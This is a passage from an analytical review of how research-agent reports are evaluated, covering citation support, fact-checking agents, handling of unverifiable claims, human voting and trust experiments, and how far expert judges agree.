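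Pages that change are harder to handle, because a report that quoted a price correctly will fail the check once the site changes the price. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by checking claims against the text the agent retrieved when it wrote the report. This also avoids problems with paywalls and blocking, and it is the fairest test of whether the agent read its sources correctly. But it requires the system's logs, which outsiders can't get for most commercial products. A reader who follows the link will also still find a different price.

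### Partial support and several sources

Many citations support only part of the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, has an AI judge compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. Almost every citation led to a real paper, but 15.9% of those papers didn't support the claim, and another 28.1% supported only part of it. The failure rate is therefore 16% if partial support counts as a pass and 44% if it doesn't.

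A strict rule that requires the cited page to support every detail makes sense if one unsupported detail could mislead someone. If a page confirms that a city bought 40 electric buses but doesn't mention the claimed date, a transport planner may not care, but a journalist writing a timeline would. Splitting the sentence into two claims solves this case, but it changes the number of claims and therefore every percentage based on that number. Two checkers that split sentences differently can give the same report different scores even if they agree on every fact.

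Some claims need more than one cited page to support them. Suppose a report says an electric bus costs 50% more than a diesel one, and cites one page that prices the electric bus at $900,000 and another that prices the diesel bus at $600,000. The pages support the claim together, but FACT checks each one separately, so a strict judge would record two failures. This penalises the agent for combining sources, which is a large part of what a research report is for. Hirsch and colleagues instead test whether the cited passages together support the claim.

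The judge also makes mistakes. For FACT, Du and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on 100 claim-source pairs. It agreed on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. If 80 of 100 citations actually supported their claims, a judge with these rates would pass 0.96 × 80 + 0.08 × 20 = 78.4 citations on average, which is close to the correct total.

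Other tests were less reassuring. When Hirsch and colleagues had people sort 50 sentences by type of error, their method matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two people labeling separately agreed with a kappa of 0.71, so the task isn't easy for people either. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the judge and human labels on 100 checks was 0.62. A gap of two or three points between agents is therefore weak evidence that one cites better than the other, especially if the figures come from different checkers.

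### Unsupported claims that are true

Three cases from *Deep FinResearch Bench* show what a failed check can mean. In the first, an agent wrote that Britain's competition regulator had closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. It cited the government's page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. The link worked and the page was an excellent source, so only a reader who compared the claim with the text would have noticed the error.

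In the second case, an agent wrote that the software company Synopsys was buying Ansys for about $35 billion. This was true, but the link to the cited press release returned a "not found" error. The Wayback Machine had no copy, and Haque and colleagues concluded that the address had never existed. In the third case, an agent wrote that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares. This was also true, but the cited page didn't mention the number.

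All three fail the citation check, but only the first misstates a fact. In OpenAI's reports, 10.8% of claims are unsupported, and an investor who treated that figure as an error rate would be badly misled. Supporters of citation checks can answer that the investor can't tell which unsupported claims are true without researching them again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

Citation checks are harder to apply to reports by people. Haque and colleagues found that professional analysts' reports, which scored higher than the agents' on overall quality, often lack citations. A strict recall measure would therefore rate many of them below the agents' reports. It may be reasonable to hold agents to a stricter standard, because unlike analysts they have no reputation to lose and no employer who can ask for their sources.

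A claim can also pass the check and still be false, like the outdated bus price, which FACT would count as an effective citation.

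## Checking whether the claims are true

A checker has to look beyond the cited page to catch the outdated bus price. Citation checks also miss claims that have no citation, like the claim that the solar panels can survive a hurricane. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited source may also be disputed or cherry-picked. Some web pages are wrong, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) finds that misleading documents lead research agents to false conclusions. Evaluators who want to know whether a report is true therefore search for evidence themselves, including evidence the report doesn't cite.

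The names of the measures can mislead. The "factual accuracy" score in *DR³-Eval* (2026) and the "factuality" score in *Nomad* (2026) both measure citation support. *DailyReport* (2026) also has a factuality score, but its checker searches the web for each claim and treats the cited page as one piece of evidence among several. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that no benchmark yet audits the whole chain from the claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

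### From biographies to research reports

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for short biographies and split each one into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. People then checked every fact against Wikipedia:

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Splitting the sentences into individual facts mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

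The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. A report on electric buses doesn't meet them, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supports a forecast of battery prices, the purchase price matters more than the year a depot opened, and web pages often conflict. Accuracy also fell towards the end of the biographies, which were only about 150 words long, so this decline could be a bigger problem in a report of several thousand words.

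The score also depends on which source the claims are checked against. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked claims from biographies against the person's Wikipedia article. For methods that write long responses, this lowered precision (the share of claims that pass) by about 20 points and changed their ranking.

SAFE, a method introduced in 2024, checks facts using Google instead of Wikipedia. It runs several searches for each fact and judges the fact from the snippets in the results. This is reasonable for checking someone's birthplace. But the evidence for a claim about how far electric buses travel in winter may be in a table halfway through a technical paper, with the test conditions explained on another page, and a snippet will rarely include both.

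### How a fact-checking agent works

*DeepResearchEval* gives the job to an agent that investigates each statement in context:

1. The agent divides the report into segments, so that it can check them in parallel without holding the whole report in view.
2. It extracts statements from each segment that involve things like numbers, dates, events, places or people.
3. It searches the web for evidence on each statement, with the surrounding segment and the original task to help it interpret the statement.
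4. It labels the statement "right" if the evidence supports it, "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" if there isn't enough evidence.
5. It records the label with its evidence and reasoning. A report's score is the number of right statements divided by the number of all statements.

The researchers ran this on 100 reports from each of nine systems in 2025. These are the averages per report for five of them:

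| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% |
| Gemini | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% |
| Claude | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |

Perplexity had the lowest score of the nine systems, although it had the best citation accuracy of the four research agents that Du and colleagues first tested. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and product versions differed, but they are a reason not to treat citation accuracy as a proxy for truth.

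To validate the agent, four experts labelled 80 statements. The agent agreed with them on 73% of the statements when "wrong" and "unknown" were both counted as negative. Another expert, with help from GPT-5.2, then re-examined 20 disputed statements and sided with the agent on 70% of them. If the agent and the experts were right whenever they agreed, the agent was right about 92% of the time and the experts about 81%. Both figures are probably too high, because people and agents can make the same mistake. An expert who uses an AI model to settle disputes between people and an AI agent also isn't entirely neutral. Even so, the experts may be less accurate checkers than the agent.

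### How often specialists are right

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check reports written by research agents. The students had published in fields such as public health, environmental engineering and control theory. Each wrote six research questions on topics they knew well, and three agents, including OpenAI's and Google's, wrote reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each agent. The final test set had 15 reports, which implies only five students.

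A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. The researchers therefore sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to the report or that an AI checker had flagged as likely errors. They also hid claims they already knew to be true or false among the sampled ones.

To make an unsupported claim, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error. For example, one sentence credited a 2025 paper with a finding about genes that spread antibiotic resistance and a 2012 paper with a finding about natural resistance in soil bacteria, and the researchers swapped the two papers. Other alterations reversed cause and effect or stretched a finding beyond the conditions of the study. The researchers then only had to confirm that they had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim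 from scratch. For the supported claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, and both an AI model and a person confirmed that the source backed each one.

The specialists were right about 60.8% of the hidden claims, although they reported high confidence and knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Marking every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims had planted errors (the planned share was 80%). That is a better baseline than the 50% expected from a coin flip. Depending on how they did on the 23 supported claims, the specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors. This is a poor result for people checking reports in their own fields, but it doesn't mean that they would misjudge 39% of the claims in an ordinary report, which may contain a much smaller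 share of unsupported claims. In the test set without planted errors, only 27% of the claims were unsupported.

### Audit, then score

Most benchmarks treat experts' labels as the truth, so an AI checker loses a point whenever it disagrees with them, even if the expert was wrong. Huang and colleagues propose letting the checker contest the label first, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts label the claims, which gives a first version of the benchmark.
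2. An AI checker, the challenger, gives its own verdict on every claim.
3. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence and reasoning.
4. An auditor compares this case with the one for the current label, and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
5. The researchers score the challenger against the corrected labels.

The same specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. In the last round they got at most 13 of the 143 claims wrong. Becoming suspicious of everything would have left them at 84%, so that alone can't explain the improvement.

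The extra rounds of labelling took fairly little time. The whole project took more than 400 hours, and the first round accounted for about two thirds of the experts' time on the test set. The last round took less than 6%, because fewer disputes were left and the experts already knew the material.

### Did the specialists just defer to the AI?

An expert who reads a confident argument with links may accept it because it sounds good. Huang and colleagues told the specialists that both they and the AI checkers would make mistakes, and didn't tell them how good each checker was. They also published a breakdown of what happened when a specialist and a checker agreed or disagreed. Its totals match the first audit round, and converting its percentages to counts gives this:

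| Specialist's first verdict | AI checker's verdict | Hidden claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists were clearly weighing the arguments, since they switched to the checker's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong. If they had adopted the checker's verdict every time, they would have scored 73% instead of 80%.

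This evidence comes from only 23 cases, which involve the weakest of the three checkers. A stronger checker makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may be harder to spot. The specialists also saw the same claims in every round, and no comparison group looked at the claims again without AI arguments, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

The last row of the table shows cases where the specialist and the checker made the same mistake, so there was no dispute to audit and the wrong label stayed. Only a later challenger that disagrees with the label can expose the error. If all the challengers rely on the same search engine and similar models, some errors may never be audited.

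### A stronger checker, at a price

The two later challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, searches broadly and summarises the documents it finds. Then it asks detailed questions about each document, since a summary may leave out the detail that shows whether the claim is true. If the evidence still isn't enough, it searches again.

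When both ran on GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of the test claims correctly and SAFE judged 55.9% correctly. SAFE did worse than labeling every claim as supported, which would have scored about 60%. Its main failing was that it accepted only 41% of the supported sentences.

Some of this is due to the scoring. SAFE judges atomic facts, but the test requires one verdict per sentence, and a single rejected fact makes the whole sentence count as unsupported. If a checker correctly accepts 80% of true facts, a true sentence containing four of them passes only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Snippet-based checkers also seem to reject too many true claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested VeriScore, a similar method, on claims where two human annotators agreed. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

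DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage, since its own challenges had helped shape the labels. The hidden claims are a fairer test because their answers were fixed in advance, and no rival scored higher on those. On two older datasets, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 85% and 82% of the labels, but on a third, ExpertQA, it agreed with only 55%. Experts rejudged 30 of the disagreements between DeepFact-Eval and the ExpertQA labels without seeing either verdict, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

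DeepFact-Eval is expensive. It costs $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims, while the AI judge in DeepResearch Bench costs $0.13 for a whole report. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. A developer could afford to check a sample of reports before a release, but probably not after every change.

### More claims, more errors?

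A cautious agent can raise its share of correct claims by writing less. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the company MiroMind, counted the correct, wrong and unverifiable claims in reports from 13 systems on 70 tasks. Its checker is based on the one in *DeepResearchEval*. These are the totals for seven systems, with two ways of turning them into a score:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Unverifiable | Correct, of all claims | Correct, of verifiable claims |
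|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3,335 | 170 | 496 | 83.4% | 95.1% |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 | 81.8% | 95.9% |
| Manus | 1,972 | 191 | 459 | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Gemini | 4,039 | 526 | 1,068 | 71.7% | 88.5% |
| Claude | 2,838 | 338 | 910 | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| Grok | 1,924 | 368 | 699 | 64.3% | 83.9% |
| Doubao | 3,890 | 780 | 1,393 | 64.2% | 83.3% |

Gemini's agent made 1,632 more claims than OpenAI's: 704 more correct ones, 356 more wrong ones and 572 more that the checker couldn't verify. A reader who switched from OpenAI's reports to Gemini's would therefore get about one additional wrong claim for every two additional correct ones. An analyst who is looking for leads and will check them anyway might accept that, but a councillor who plans to quote the report probably shouldn't.

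The trade-off that *MiroEval* describes between precision and volume is weak. The correlation between the number of claims and the share that are correct, calculated from the totals for all 13 systems, is only about −0.2. Grok's agent made relatively few claims and still got many of them wrong, while MiroThinker-H1 made more correct claims than OpenAI's agent and slightly fewer wrong ones. MiroThinker is MiroMind's own product, and MiroMind based half of these tasks on how people had used its system in internal testing, so MiroThinker might do less well on other tasks. But even without MiroThinker, the systems differ enough to show that a long report doesn't have to be inaccurate.

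### What to do with unverifiable claims

For every system in *MiroEval*, the checker found more claims it could not verify than claims that were wrong, so the scores depend heavily on how unverified claims are treated. Counting them as failures, as *MiroEval* and *DeepResearchEval* do, puts OpenAI's agent ahead of MiroThinker-H1 and Gemini's ahead of Claude's. Leaving them out reverses both rankings.

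If unverifiable claims count as failures, an agent loses points for a true fact from an obscure source or a paywalled journal, and it does best by repeating claims that appear on many websites. If they don't count at all, an agent can fill a report with precise figures that nobody can confirm. *Nomad* gives a claim 0.25 points if the checker can't retrieve its cited source, because a missing source doesn't contradict the claim. But the 0.25 is arbitrary, and an invented fact with an irretrievable source gets the same credit as a true one.

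As with citations, it is better to publish separate counts, as *MiroEval* does, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

On the 30 tasks in *MiroEval* that came with files, such as a spreadsheet or an image, the checker could also label a claim "conflict" when sources disagreed about it. It used this label for about 5% of the claims in Gemini's reports. The label doesn't show which source is right, which is often what the reader most needs to know.

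### Facts the report leaves out

The share of correct claims doesn't measure what a report leaves out. A bus report that covers only purchase prices could be 100% correct and still lead a city to buy buses it can't charge. Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, and later researchers tried to fix it by also measuring recall.

The simplest version just requires enough correct claims. An evaluator picks a target number, K, and gives full recall to any text with at least K correct claims:

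recall = correct claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The choice of K can change which agent ranks higher. In *MiroEval*, OpenAI's reports averaged 48 correct claims and Gemini's averaged 58. If K is 40, both have full recall, and OpenAI's agent scores higher (0.91 to 0.84) because it is more precise. If K is 80, Gemini's scores higher (0.72 to 0.69). Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims from a pool of models, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing the pool changed the score of identical responses by more than 0.1.

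F1@K also treats all correct claims alike, so ten facts about the history of trams would make up for saying nothing about charging. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead retrieves documents on the question, extracts a list of reference facts from them and measures how many the response covers, taking their importance into account. This comes much closer to measuring what a reader would call an omission. But the list is in effect a rubric, so it can have the same gaps.

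### Separate verdicts on the citation and the fact

An evaluator who checks both citation support and truth can lose information by merging them into one score. Wu and colleagues therefore keep them apart in *CompareDR*. When their AI judge is unsure about a claim that could affect its assessment of a report, it can ask a second model to check that claim. The second model first opens the pages cited in the same paragraph and gives two verdicts:

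- The citation verdict depends only on the cited pages. They can support the claim fully, support it partly, contradict it or provide too little material, and a claim can also have no citation.
- The verdict on the fact can draw on any evidence.

If the cited pages don't settle whether the claim is true, the checker searches further. It can then revise its verdict on the fact, but not on the citation. The outdated bus price would get a supported citation but a contradicted fact, so that agent needs to look for newer sources. The correct price with an irrelevant link would get an unsupported citation but a supported fact, so that agent needs to keep better track of where it found things.

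In one case, Gemini's agent described the temperatures at which a "spinning cone column" removes alcohol from wine, but it cited a study of GoLo, a different technology with no moving parts. With this information, the judge lowered the report's mark on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3. Checking can also raise a mark. OpenAI's agent explained why a monitoring program can use more memory when it sends its data elsewhere, and the judge raised the mark from 4 to 5 after the official documentation confirmed the explanation.

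The checker made mistakes too. It sometimes got a publication year wrong, and the system sometimes lowered a mark because a source couldn't be opened, although the instructions say that failing to open a page is not evidence against a claim. The checker also checks only the claims the judge sends it, so a false statement that looks harmless will probably go unchecked.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether these checks brought the judge closer to human preferences. A reviewer had compared 80 pairs of reports, with ties allowed. The judge agreed with the reviewer on 69 of the 80 pairs, whether or not it used the results of the checks.

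## Whether readers prefer the more accurate report

The fact-checks in *CompareDR* may have made no difference because the reviewer cared little about accuracy, or because the paired reports were about equally accurate. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who relies on preference ratings. If readers tend to prefer the more accurate report, an evaluator can collect votes and skip the expensive fact-checking. Otherwise, votes may reward reports that only look well sourced.

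Suppose two reports on electric buses are identical except that one gives the current price of $900,000 and the other gives an outdated price of $700,000, each with a citation. A voter who knows the market will choose the first. Anyone else would have to open both sources and compare their dates. If few voters do that, the vote will be close to even.

### An audit from 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four search engines that answered in prose with citations. They asked each one 1,450 questions, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. A rater first saw an answer without its citations and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it was helpful and informative. The rater then saw the citations and checked them.

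Overall, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their statement (precision). The products have changed a great deal since then, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison with usefulness is more relevant here:

| Search engine | Perceived usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
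| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that usefulness had a correlation of −0.53 with recall and −0.96 with precision. The four engines' averages in the table reproduce both figures, so each correlation rests on only four points and is weak evidence that people preferred badly sourced answers. The negative correlation with recall depends entirely on YouChat, which cited very little, and becomes +0.96 when YouChat is left out. The correlation with precision stays negative whichever engine is left out, although the usefulness scores all lie within 0.3 points of each other.

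The raters may also have had good reasons to prefer answers with weaker citations. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two pages about biological evolution. Both citations were accurate, but the answer didn't address the question. YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations. Liu and colleagues think this kind of close paraphrasing explains the pattern, and they don't believe that citing well has to make an engine less useful.

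Because the raters judged usefulness with the citations hidden, the audit can't show whether the sight of citations sways people.

### What moved votes in Search Arena

Voters in Search Arena saw both answers with their citations and could open them. To find out what went with a winning answer, Miroyan and colleagues added features such as length to the Bradley-Terry model. Each feature gets a coefficient, β, which is the amount it adds to the log-odds of winning when one answer has one unit more of it. If the two systems are otherwise equal, the chance of winning is:

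P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For length, β is 0.334, which moves an even contest to about 58%.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |

Units in the table are steps on a normalised scale rather than single words or citations, so a developer can't use it to work out how many citations to add. But the effects are large enough to matter. An effect of 0.334 equals about 58 points on the usual leaderboard scale, and only 35 points separated first and second place on Search Arena in March 2026.

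The last two rows are the most worrying for supporters of votes, because the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations are almost the same. If voters were checking sources, supporting citations should have helped much more. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. In a summary of the project, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources".

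That is somewhat stronger than the data support. The citation-support analysis covered only about 800 conversations and relied on an AI model to compare each claim with its cited page. It is also only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. An answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of both kinds, so both coefficients may partly reflect length or coverage. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were attached to inferences that departed only subtly from the page, and a careful voter might have accepted those.

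Voters were slightly more likely to choose answers that cited community sites and social media, and slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. Some of the losing answers had used a broad Wikipedia article for a question about recent news, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show poor judgement.

Accuracy on short factual questions explains little of the voting in Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues gave ten of the models 500 questions from the SimpleQA test. GPT-4o mini with search got 91.2% right and had an average win rate of 29.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right and had a win rate of 66.7%. Voters can therefore strongly prefer one system to another that is about as good at looking up facts. But all ten models scored between 89% and 93%, so this comparison can't show whether voters would overlook a large difference in accuracy.

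Another comparison suggests they wouldn't always. Voters preferred models with web search to a model without it by 126 to 90, with 99 ties, and the gap was clearest on factual lookups. Citations may have helped the search models, but they can't be the whole explanation, because voters in Text Arena also favoured search on factual lookups when the citations were hidden.

### Same text, different citations

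The answers compared in Search Arena differ in many ways at once. Two experiments published in 2025 avoided this problem by changing the citations independently of the text.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults rate their trust in answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on a 7-point scale. The answers covered topics such as gun control and inflation. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Invalid references, which were either broken links or links to irrelevant pages, lowered trust by 0.021 points compared with valid ones, but this difference wasn't significant. Invalid references made no significant difference even in the first answer people saw, where they spent the most time.

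Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. Their test of invalid references was fairly mild, however, because they replaced only one link in each altered answer. Someone who checked a different link would have found nothing wrong.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, made all the citations random for some participants. The 303 participants asked their own questions and got answers of up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Their average trust was 7.73 out of 10 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression, citations raised trust by 0.394 points and making them random lowered it by 0.268, so random citations raised trust only about a third as much.

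This result contradicts Li and Aral less than it seems to, because most participants couldn't have noticed the bad citations. The site showed each citation as a number and displayed the web address only when someone hovered over it. Participants did this for 9.77% of the answers with citations. For those answers to account for the whole drop in ratings, people would have had to mark them down by nearly three points. The randomly cited answers that people did check averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. A chance difference between the two groups of 87 and 110 participants probably explains much of the drop. The regression treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

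These experiments don't concern long reports. They measure trust in a single answer rather than a choice between two, and they don't test whether readers notice a false statement. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to testing this, though it studied a tool that extracts data from documents. It compared three aids for checking the tool's answers: the full source text, retrieved passages and an explanation written by an AI model. People who had the explanations checked answers quickly but were less likely to detect errors. Research reports also surround their claims with fluent explanation, so they may have a similar effect.

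A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could copy long reports, change several important figures in each copy without changing its length or citations, and see how often people vote for the original.

### How often readers open the sources

Most readers of short AI answers don't open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. The study counted only the first three sources, and many of these people probably wanted a quick answer and had no reason to check it.

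Readers rarely check references, even when they are asked to evaluate accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of their answers, which voting sites don't ask of their visitors. The students checked ChatGPT's references most often, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy. A sample of 12 students is too small to give precise rates, but the results suggest that people don't routinely verify answers before judging them.

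The best data on longer reports come from Asta, a set of research tools from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of more than 200,000 queries. One of the tools writes literature reports in several sections, and clicking on a citation opens a card with the supporting excerpt. The median session with this tool lasted eight minutes, and the tool took about two minutes to respond, which left the user about six minutes if the session includes that wait. Checking 12 citations at 30 seconds each would take all six minutes and leave no time to read the report.

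Even a small share of careful voters could make votes follow accuracy, if the others voted at random. Suppose one voter in ten discovers the outdated bus price and always chooses the accurate report, while the other nine are evenly split. The accurate report then wins 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55% of the votes. But suppose the outdated report also has one unit more citations, and the other nine voters respond to this as Search Arena's coefficient implies. The accurate report's share falls to:

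0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.552) = 50.3%

An agent could therefore cancel out the votes of the careful readers by adding citations, which is much easier than doing better research.

### Correcting for length and citations

Defenders of votes reply that statisticians can subtract any influence that length and citations have on voters. Adding terms for both to the Bradley-Terry model makes its strength estimates describe how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and number of citations. Suppose A's reports are one unit longer than B's and A wins 62% of votes, a log-odds of 0.49. Subtracting 0.334 for length leaves 0.156, so A's corrected win rate is about 54%.

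Correcting for length works well if A's extra length is padding. But if A's reports are longer because they include the cost of charging equipment, the correction takes away credit that A deserves. The model can't distinguish the two cases because length is the only feature of the reports it includes.

When Miroyan and colleagues controlled jointly for length, number of citations and type of source, the models' scores moved closer together, especially among Perplexity's best models. Voters may have been rewarding style, or the better models may have written fuller answers with more evidence. The researchers warn that factuality and coverage may correlate with the number of citations, and leave this question to future work.

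Controlling for style also doesn't make voters notice errors. If two reports have the same length and number of citations, the correction changes nothing, even if one is full of outdated prices. An evaluator could add the number of unsupported claims to the model, but would first have to check the claims, which votes were supposed to make unnecessary. Arena does this checking for its optional ranking with fact-checks.

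### Expert readers and sources as leads

Another reply is that experts pay attention to sources, even if the public doesn't. Two studies offer some support for this. Haddad and colleagues found that Asta's users engaged more with supporting citations as they gained experience, and Li and Aral found that references raised trust less among people with a college degree than among people without one.

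However, a degree or experience with a tool doesn't guarantee careful checking. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle citations in academic papers. Of the 30 peer reviewers who answered, 76.7% said they don't thoroughly check references, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Because they were describing their own habits, the true rate of checking may be even lower. The specialists in *DeepFact* had strong incentives to check carefully but still missed many of the planted errors. Experts' attention to citations is a reason to prefer them as voters, but it is a poor substitute for checking the claims.

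Defenders can also argue that readers value extra sources as leads. A transport planner might find a link to another city's bus contract useful, even if the contract doesn't support the sentence that cites it. If so, the positive coefficient for irrelevant citations would reflect a real benefit.

This is plausible for researchers. In Asta, users who clicked through to a paper were much more likely to come back, and users often revisited old reports and their evidence. People also open sources for reasons other than suspicion. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, found from interviews that readers checked sources mainly out of interest in the topic, and less because of trust.

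Wanting citations as leads is a less convincing explanation for the public's votes. People who want leads should open at least some of them, but click rates on short answers are very low. A voter might still like having the links for later, but we can't tell from the votes whether that is the reason or the voter was impressed by a long row of citations. Logging which pages each voter opens, before and after the vote, would help to separate the two. Even if the leads are valuable to the planner, they don't help a councillor who quotes the $700,000 price without opening any of them.

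## How far people agree, and what agreement with them proves

Ratings from readers who rarely open the sources could still be useful for checking automated scoring, if those readers agree on which reports are better. Hwang and colleagues identified 17 benchmarks for systems that write research reports, and 12 of them support their scoring with evidence that it agrees with human judgments. The usual argument is that an AI judge can stand in for an expert if it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, but that standard is easy to meet if experts agree very little.

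### Two experts on the same pair

Hwang and colleagues tested ScholarQA-CS2, their own institute's benchmark of computer-science questions. They recruited five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, through the freelance site Upwork. For each of 200 questions, the experts ranked reports from three of six systems. These rankings produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair.

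The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark's score agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time. Both figures look like coin flips, but they are better than that. An expert could prefer either report or call a tie, so chance agreement is below 50%. If each expert called a tie on a share t of the pairs and split the rest evenly, two experts answering at random would agree this often:

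chance agreement = t² + (1 − t)² / 2

For any tie rate between 10% and 50%, this gives a chance agreement of 33% to 42%. The experts' 55.0% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which is low for people with relevant training.

The 82.9% agreement that Hwang and colleagues report with half credit for ties can't be right as described. Agreement was 55.0% without that credit, and even if every disagreement had involved a tie, half credit would have raised it to only 77.5%. The 82.9% would make sense if they had given full credit. In that case, the experts named opposite winners on 17.1% of pairs, and half credit would put agreement at about 69%.

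When two experts disagree, no judge can match both, so even an ideal judge would agree with the individual verdicts at most 77.5% of the time. The benchmark agreed with them much less often. The experts' disagreements explain only part of this, because the benchmark matched them only 62.4% of the time even on the pairs where they agreed with each other. Five other set-ups, with judge models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not do much better, agreeing with the experts between 51.5% and 57.1% of the time.

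### Ranking systems and ranking reports

The benchmark agreed with the experts somewhat better on whole systems (a tau-b of 0.40) than on individual reports (0.25). These are the overall rankings of the systems:

| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| The Allen Institute's agent | 1 | 1 |
| A small model trained on answers from the institute's service | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 |
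| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Six systems form only 15 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.13. The experts and the benchmark order four pairs differently, and three of those four involve Elicit. Without Elicit, the reported tau rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers think that converting all reports to a common format may have made Elicit's reports less appealing to the experts. If so, part of the disagreement comes from how they ran the study.

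Averaging over many questions can make a judge's ranking of agents much more reliable. If a judge prefers the better agent's report on 58% of questions, the better agent would win the majority of 100 independent questions about 94% of the time. But averaging reduces only random errors. If a judge overrates Elicit's reports on most questions, adding more questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

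Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for smaller sets of systems, using the experts' ranking to choose them:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Benchmark with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

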